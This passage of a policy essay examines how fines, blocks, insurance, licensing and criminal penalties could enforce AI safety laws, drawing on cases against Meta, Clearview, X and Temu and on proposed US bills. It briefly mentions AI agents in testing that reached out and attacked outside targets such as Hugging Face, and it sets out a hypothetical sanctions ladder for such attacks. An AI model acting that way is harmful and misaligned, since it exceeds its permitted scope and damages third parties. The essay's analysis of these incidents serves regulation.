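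The regulator also gave Meta about five months to stop the transfers. Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it had no lawful way to move data, so the order threatened far more revenue than the fine did. But in July 2023, before the deadline, a new agreement between the EU and the United States took effect and let Meta continue the transfers lawfully. Governments had been negotiating the agreement for thousands of companies, not only Meta. Even so, if much of the economy depends on a developer's models, that developer might also expect governments to find a way around a disruptive order.

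### Clearview AI and the limits of a border

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces and government agencies. Its database holds more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for using Europeans' faces this way.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France also ordered the company to delete the data of people in the country. Clearview sent no proof of compliance within the two-month deadline, so the French regulator charged it another €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* by the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection regulators. The Dutch regulator threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview ignored its orders, according to Privacy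 Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Including that threatened amount, the penalties total about €101 million.

By April 2025, Clearview had not paid any of its European fines, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italian colleagues. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU that a regulator could seize, and no treaty requires American courts to collect a European regulator's fine.

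Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the decision fining Clearview, but nobody from the company came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the country's regulator had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" Clearview and did not expect to collect it. Italy's regulator was still working with the FTC to notify the company three years after fining it, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

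The deletion orders were no more effective. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could not tell from a public photo whether someone was French, and so could not delete French residents' data. That claim served Clearview's interests, but the difficulty is real, and Anthropic had a similar one when it could not sort Fable 5's users by nationality. A national order to delete part of a worldwide database may in practice require the company to search or destroy all of it. The problem is worse for a frontier model, because nobody can delete its weights only for France.

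In Britain, by contrast, Clearview has fought in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled for Clearview, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal found in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) that the ICO did have jurisdiction, and sent the case back. Clearview got permission to appeal again that December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

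Clearview was still contesting the £7.5 million fine in October 2026, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. The company has an interest in exaggerating, but the claim is plausible because the database is essentially its product. If so, deletion would cost Clearview far more than the fine, provided someone could enforce the order.

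Regulators have instead looked for people within their reach. The Dutch authority warned organizations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Criminal law lets prosecutors act across the EU, and managers could be arrested if they travel there.

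Uber is a much easier target for the Dutch regulator, which fined it €825 million in August 2026 for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them. Gore-Langton (2026) explains in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the regulator handles Uber's privacy cases for the whole EU because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam. Uber has offices, contracts and income in Europe that it would lose if it behaved like Clearview.

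A frontier developer that sells subscriptions in Europe is in Uber's position, while one that publishes its weights from abroad and sells nothing there is closer to Clearview's, as DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator suggested.

### Brazil's block of X

Brazil showed that a country can put heavy pressure on a foreign company without waiting for it to pay a fine. In 2024 Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to suspend accounts accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X called this censorship and closed its Brazilian office in August. After it failed to name a new legal representative, de Moraes ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the site nationwide.

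De Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls, to secure fines X had not paid. The court then took about $3 million from the two companies' bank accounts. X appointed a representative, blocked the disputed user accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about $5 million. De Moraes lifted the block on X on 8 October, after 39 days.

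The fines alone had not persuaded X to comply. The block shut it out of one of its largest markets for as long as it refused, and with its accounts frozen, refusing to pay no longer saved it money. It's hard to say which measure mattered more, because both were in force at the same time.

Much of the harm fell on users. The dispute concerned a limited number of accounts, but the block cut off more than 20 million people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. They lost a place to read news and argue about politics in the weeks before municipal elections. Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise a user's location, to reach X risked a fine of about $9,000 a day. Freezing Starlink's money also held a separate company, with other shareholders, responsible for X's conduct.

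Supporters of the block can reply that no milder measures were left, because X had defied court orders and removed the people who could be held responsible for its conduct. This is a good argument against letting a company choose which courts to obey, but a weaker defense of fining ordinary users. A government that wanted to silence critics could also use the same tools.

Blocking a hosted AI model would similarly interrupt people's work and probably get a quick response from the developer. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about four weeks of Italy's order. But a block only stops people in one country from reaching a service. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents sought out their target.

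### The EU's platform fines

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, twice the maximum percentage the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It had opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine covered a blue checkmark that misleadingly suggested X had verified an account, poor transparency about advertising, and a failure to give researchers access to public data.

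X, Musk and xAI Holdings each appealed in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X still proposed a plan to fix the violations, and the Commission accepted it in July. X had already relabeled its "verified" users as "premium", and it has six months to carry out the other measures, subject to an independent audit, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). That deadline falls more than three years after the case opened.

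It makes financial sense for X to change its practices while disputing the fine, because a different label and better access for researchers cost little. If X kept refusing to comply, it could face periodic penalties, which under the DSA can reach 5 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. At that maximum, a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose a quarter of its European revenue for as long as the delay lasted. The AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models does not provide for daily penalties.

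An appeal can also delay collection, because a company can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case continues. In September 2026 the US Justice Department sought to join X's case on the company's side. It argued that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction and had ignored the legal separation between X, Musk and his other companies. The Commission denied targeting any nationality, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. The State Department had earlier imposed sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. A European fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction.

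The case against Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, has more in common with AI safety enforcement because it concerned a bad risk assessment. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, the largest DSA fine at that point (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often its customers would encounter illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread them.

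The Commission had evidence from sources other than Temu. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent organization bought products from the site and tested them. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs authorities supplied further data. An enforcer could similarly hire experts to check a developer's claims about a released model, but outsiders cannot buy an internal prototype to test.

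The fine came 19 months after the Commission opened the case. Temu then had three months to submit a plan, which the Commission approved in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to take adequate measures against the sale of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). That is a separate duty, so the finding does not show that Temu repeated its first violation. But it shows that a danger can remain after a regulator has spent two years correcting a company's description of it.

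Meta's latest case is moving even more slowly. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, alleging that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission decides on a fine.

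### What the cases suggest for AI fines

The table compares the completed sanctions. X does not publish its revenue, and the Temu figure is based on the turnover of its parent company, PDD.

| Case | Fine as a share of yearly revenue | Delay | Compliance | Later allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, United States, 2019 | 9% | 16 months from investigation to settlement | Paid and set up a privacy program | The FTC alleged violations of the order in 2023 |
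| Meta, EU data transfers, 2023 | 1.1% | 33 months from inquiry to fine | Continued transfers under a new agreement | None over transfers under the new agreement |
| Clearview, four EU countries | Unknown, but over ten times its reported $9 million in US government contracts | Still unpaid in April 2025, almost three years after the Greek fine | Ignored the fines and orders | Regulators say the violations continued |
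| X, Brazil, 2024 | Unknown | 39 days from block to return | Named a representative, blocked accounts and paid | De Moraes fined X about 8.1 million reais in February 2025 for not handing over a user's account data |
| X, EU, 2025 | Unknown | Almost 24 months from proceedings to fine | Plan accepted; fine under appeal | Investigation of its chatbot Grok |
| Temu, EU, 2026 | 0.4% | 19 months from proceedings to fine | Plan accepted | Preliminary finding on a separate duty |

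Regulators often set fines far below a percentage cap. Temu's fine was about 7 percent of the DSA maximum if PDD's turnover is the right basis, and Meta's 2023 fine was a little over a quarter of the GDPR maximum. The AI Act would allow a fine of up to about $1.5 billion for a company of OpenAI's size. A fine at Temu's proportion of that cap would be $100 million, and one at Meta's would be about $410 million.

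That changes the earlier calculation considerably. The maximum fine would deter an early release worth $48 million if the chance of having to pay it were only 3.2 percent. The chance would have to be about 12 percent for a $410 million fine and 48 percent for a $100 million fine. Even the smallest of these fines would deter far more than SB 53's $1 million, so the European approach looks clearly better on the size of fines. Its weakness is that the Commission is likely to impose less than the law allows, especially on a first offender.

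Turnover is also a poor basis for fining some AI developers. A laboratory could raise €10 billion from investors and train a dangerous model before it sold anything. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be €15 million, or 0.15 percent of the money it raised. This problem seldom arises with platforms, because a platform needs many users before it can do much harm, and by then it usually has large revenues.

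Slow repairs are also easier to accept from platforms than from AI developers. X's checkmark misled people every day until X changed it, but each further day added only a little harm. A developer with an insecure test environment might cause no harm for a year and then a great deal in a weekend. A fine two years later could still influence other developers, but a plan to repair the test environment would come too late.

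## Ways to give the remedies more force, and their costs

The state safety laws do not let an enforcer fine a rich developer enough to outweigh the profit from a breach, or take away its permission to build models. Members of Congress and researchers have proposed ways to do both, but most of these proposals would fix one weakness and create another.

### Larger caps and daily fines

A legislature can make fines larger by tying the cap to something that grows with the company. The European Union uses turnover, but that does not raise the cap for a laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing. SB 1047 would have used the cost of training, which such a laboratory still has to pay. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. At ten percent of training cost, the cap for a $500 million model would be $50 million. If a competitor built an equally capable model a year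 later for a tenth of the price, as Epoch AI's best guess implies, its cap would be $5 million.

Training cost is also hard to define. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the computing used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat a run that failed partway. They were discussing which models a law should cover, but a company facing a fine set as a percentage of training cost would raise the same questions.

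Yearly spending on research might be a steadier basis for the cap. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a 10 percent cap would have allowed a fine of up to $500 million. That is slightly more than the $480 million needed to deter the early release in the example above, where the company had a one-in-ten chance of paying. But a developer could lower its cap by spending less on safety research or by labeling research as something else.

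Daily fines address delay because the total grows for as long as a company keeps breaking the rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would owe "not less than $1,000,000 per day".

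Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes this as a fine for operating without government clearance, but the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, not to pass them.

The fine of $1 million a day is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. The minimum is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue. In the early-release example, the new model earned about $6.8 million a day, so even a company certain to pay the minimum fine would be almost $6 million a day better off. But a developer with $20 million in yearly revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 20 days.

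Setting the fine as a percentage of turnover avoids that imbalance. The Digital Services Act's ceiling for periodic penalties, 5 percent of average daily turnover, would be about $6.8 million a day for OpenAI. That would cancel the income from a model that raised revenue by 5 percent, but only if the fine ran from the first day of the breach. The European penalties start only once a company fails to comply with a decision or request, so the company keeps what it earned before then.

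Backdating the fine would take away those earnings but make it expensive for developers to report their own breaches. A developer that discovered and reported a 200-day-old breach would owe 200 days of fines. The law could limit this by charging much less for the days before a voluntary report.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Higher caps on fines don't help when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents. An insurer that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to inspect a developer's testing and charge careless companies more, even before a court found a violation.

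The policy would have to cover $300 billion to change the earlier example, in which a developer worth $200 billion ran a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of a $2 trillion accident. Removing that risk cost $500 million a year, so the safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurer together stood to lose $500 billion. The premium would also have to fall once the developer adopted the safeguard.

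Insurers may be unable to provide that. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that a company must publish before it sells shares. In it, Anthropic warned that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 describe risks to investors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One passage warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

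The warning about expertise is as serious as the one about capacity. Insurers price car insurance from millions of past claims, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If an insurer underestimates the risk, the premium gives the developer little reason to be careful. If no insurer will sell a policy, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban, even though the legislature never voted for one.

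Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor owners must buy insurance and also contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor costs more than its owner's insurance covers. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to watch its competitors' safety. But the nuclear law also caps the owners' liability, so victims or the government bear any losses above the cap.

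A bond is simpler. The developer would deposit money or a bank guarantee, and the state would keep some of it if a court found a violation. This would make collection more certain, and would have helped the European regulators that Clearview AI never paid, but it would not make the violation easier to prove. At 5 percent, tying up $1 billion would cost $50 million a year, about nine hours of OpenAI's revenue. A small developer might be unable to raise the deposit.

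### Personal liability for executives

The managers who decide to release a model early do not pay the company's fine, but personal liability would penalize them too. A mild version would require the chief executive to certify each year that the company had followed its safety framework, much as American chief executives already certify financial reports. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could be fined or, in serious cases, imprisoned. Mark Zuckerberg and the chief executive of Rite Aid had to make similar certifications under their companies' settlements with the FTC.

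Such a rule gives safety staff a useful argument inside the company, because the chief executive needs their records before signing. But an executive whose liability depends on knowledge has a reason not to ask questions, and one who fears prosecution may tell staff to write less down. Punishing recklessness as well as deliberate lies would reduce the incentive not to ask, but in a field with few technical standards, an executive may not know in advance what a court will call reckless.

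Criminal penalties are also harder to impose than fines because a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A prison term may therefore deter less than one would expect from its length. The advantage of prison is that a company cannot serve the sentence for a manager.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with far harsher penalties, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

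Under the bill, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities from other models. None of the enacted state safety laws includes a power to destroy a model.

The bill would also pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed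 by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

A charter would address the slowness of court orders. Officials could withdraw permission first, as with Cruise's suspended permits, and the company would then have to show it was fit to continue. The charter would cover building models as well as selling them, so the department could also act on an internal prototype like the one in the July attack.

Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that the laboratories have not backed up their promises to pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. The engineer supports it because he thinks an existential catastrophe is the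 most likely outcome of the current path.

The bill's critics object to how much it would ban. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait. The first trait listed is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the leading developers would already be breaking the law. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

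The sponsors could reply that a ban has to apply before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards it may be too late. That is a reasonable argument for an early limit, but a weaker one for attaching dissolution and long prison terms to a limit that is so hard to locate. A prosecutor would hesitate to bring such a case and a judge might read the definition narrowly, so courts might very rarely impose these penalties.

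Dissolving a company could also spread the danger. When a company closes, its creditors usually expect its assets to be sold, and the model weights may be the most valuable asset. The department could destroy a superintelligence, but the company might also own many less capable models that others would want to buy. A court would have to secure the weights before dissolving the company.

Another problem is that the pause lasts until the new department is staffed. A president or Congress that disliked the department could stop advanced development indefinitely by leaving it understaffed, while one that liked the industry could staff it with people who would approve everything.

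Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. According to Pinsent Masons, a British private member's bill would also use large fines or imprisonment to enforce a ban on developing certain dangerous systems, but private members' bills very rarely become law.

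### Licenses based on common standards

Licensing can be introduced without a ban. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes an independent regulator, licensing before release, and a single scale of risk levels for all developers. At the third of four levels, a developer could release a model only after reducing the risk with suitable safeguards. A developer would have to stop development if it expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next tests and had no adequate safeguards.

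This would make violations easier to prove than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI could interpret its own rule. Ayobami cites American banking as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the imaginary crises they used to test their finances. After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the Federal Reserve began to supply the scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses.

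Common standards can become outdated quickly. In April 2025, Ayobami gave as one example of the third level a model that lets a research team advance the state of the art more than twice as fast as a team without it. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. The two measures differ, but a regulator using Ayobami's scale might already be arguing with Anthropic about which level applied.

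### Rules for the company instead of the model

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year, whatever models they build. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies rather than product by product, partly because their products change quickly.

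They think computing thresholds are becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it. A model can also do better by taking more time on each question, which a threshold for training does not measure. And a company can keep a model just below the threshold to avoid the law.

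A company-level rule would remove one possible defense to a charge of concealing an incident, namely that the model involved used too little computing power for the reporting duty to apply. The rule could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system.

SB 53 goes partway, because its revenue test singles out large companies, but only those that have trained a frontier model. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would likewise require outside reviews only of very large developers.

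A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes easier as training costs fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-level rules to be the only kind, so a legislature could keep a separate rule for models that demonstrate a clearly dangerous ability. They take no position on how strict the duties should be. Their proposal determines who the law covers, but the penalties still have to be large enough to matter.

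### A ladder of sanctions

An enforcer with several remedies has to decide which to use first. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed escalating through them in steps, usually drawn as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and a warning, moves to civil and then criminal penalties if the company does not cooperate, and finally suspends or revokes its license. If the company corrects its conduct, the regulator can return to milder measures. The theory is that most companies will respond to mild measures if they believe the regulator can and will use harsh ones.

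Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to monitor test agents around the clock, and forbids hacking tests in any environment with a route to the internet. It then breaks the framework three times in two years. The ladder might work like this:

| Step | Trigger | Sanction | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night monitoring lapses for a week. The developer reports it within 15 days, and nobody is hurt. | Written warning | Publish a repair plan within 30 days and let an outside expert check it |
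| 2 | The same lapse happens eight months later. An auditor finds it, and the developer had not reported it. | Fine above $20 million; after 30 days without a repair, a daily fine of 5 percent of average daily turnover | Repair the monitoring; the chief executive certifies it |
| 3 | The developer runs a hacking test with a route to the internet, and its agents attack another company. | Immediate suspension of hacking tests; surrender of any gains | Outside testers approve a new environment |
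| Last resort | The developer defies the suspension. | Loss of its license to develop frontier models; a custodian seals the weights | Apply for a new license under new management |

The fine at the second step is based on the assumptions that the developer saved $5 million by leaving the night shift unstaffed and had a one-in-four chance of having to pay it. The third step stops only the dangerous tests, so customers keep their service.

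California has few of these steps: a warning, a small fine, and a suspension only if a court orders one under an older law. New York and Illinois add a somewhat larger fine for later violations, but they still have very few steps.

Escalating sanctions step by step relies on a company's breaches getting worse gradually and on the regulator seeing the early ones. That may not happen with AI developers, since the first failure anyone notices could be a disaster. The law should therefore let an enforcer go straight to a suspension when the danger is serious.

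Enforcers also have to be willing to use the most severe remedies. Boeing broke the terms of its first criminal settlement and still avoided a conviction. If hospitals and government agencies depend on a developer, it could reasonably doubt that anyone would revoke its license, so suspending one kind of test is a more believable threat.

### The case against heavier sanctions

Heavy sanctions can make developers report less. Suppose a developer that reports its own breach pays R, while one that hides it pays H if the state finds out, which happens with probability q. Looking only at the money, it should report if

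R < q × H

If concealment has a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a $100 million penalty, its expected penalty is $10 million, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty after reporting is less than that. Multiplying both penalties by ten doesn't change which option is cheaper, because that depends on the ratio between them.

SB 53 may already give developers a reason to hide incidents. A developer that reports an incident, and so reveals that it broke its framework, risks a $1 million fine. If it hides both, it risks $2 million, but if the chance of discovery is one in ten, its expected penalty is $200,000. Critics are right that a larger fine for the underlying breach would strengthen the incentive to hide. A larger fine for concealment, with a steep discount for prompt reports, would weaken it. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential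 program can usually avoid a penalty.

Smaller developers object that a large company can spread the cost of auditors, insurance and lawyers over billions in revenue, while a new competitor may have to pay before it sells anything. Strong rules could therefore protect large companies, which they were meant to restrain, from new competition. Percentage fines and spending thresholds help, but exempting small companies also exempts any dangerous models they build.

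If American developers had to stop for a year, foreign ones could overtake them and run the same risks under weaker rules. President Donald Trump argued from foreign competition at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", that the United States was well ahead of China, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Casar, some in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

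This is a serious objection to a long national pause. It is much weaker against a fine for breaking a promise or a ban on one kind of unsafe test, since neither would slow a developer down much. A company that moved abroad would also still have to follow the law if it wanted American customers, because a state can regulate what the company sells there. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want the United States to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, but their pause would take effect without one.

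Competition can also be a reason for compulsory rules. Anthropic warns in its filing that additional safety testing could harm its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. Ayobami cites an earlier version of the company's safety policy, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without them. A penalty that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least within the same market.

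Some officials and advocates accept the danger but doubt that anyone knows enough to justify drastic remedies. Governor Newsom expressed that doubt when he vetoed SB 1047. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Their caution is a reason to start with penalties for withholding information, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's daily fine for refusing tests that would show how dangerous a developer's models are.

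Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The June order against Anthropic showed how much pressure an administration can put on a company it dislikes without publishing its reasons. The power to revoke charters or dissolve companies would let it apply much more pressure, and developers might then try to please officials in ways that had nothing to do with safety. Ayobami's independent regulator would give the president less direct control over the decision, but someone would still have to appoint its leaders. Requiring a judge's approval for the longest suspensions and any dissolution would be a stronger protection, but it would bring back some of the delay that licensing was supposed to remove.
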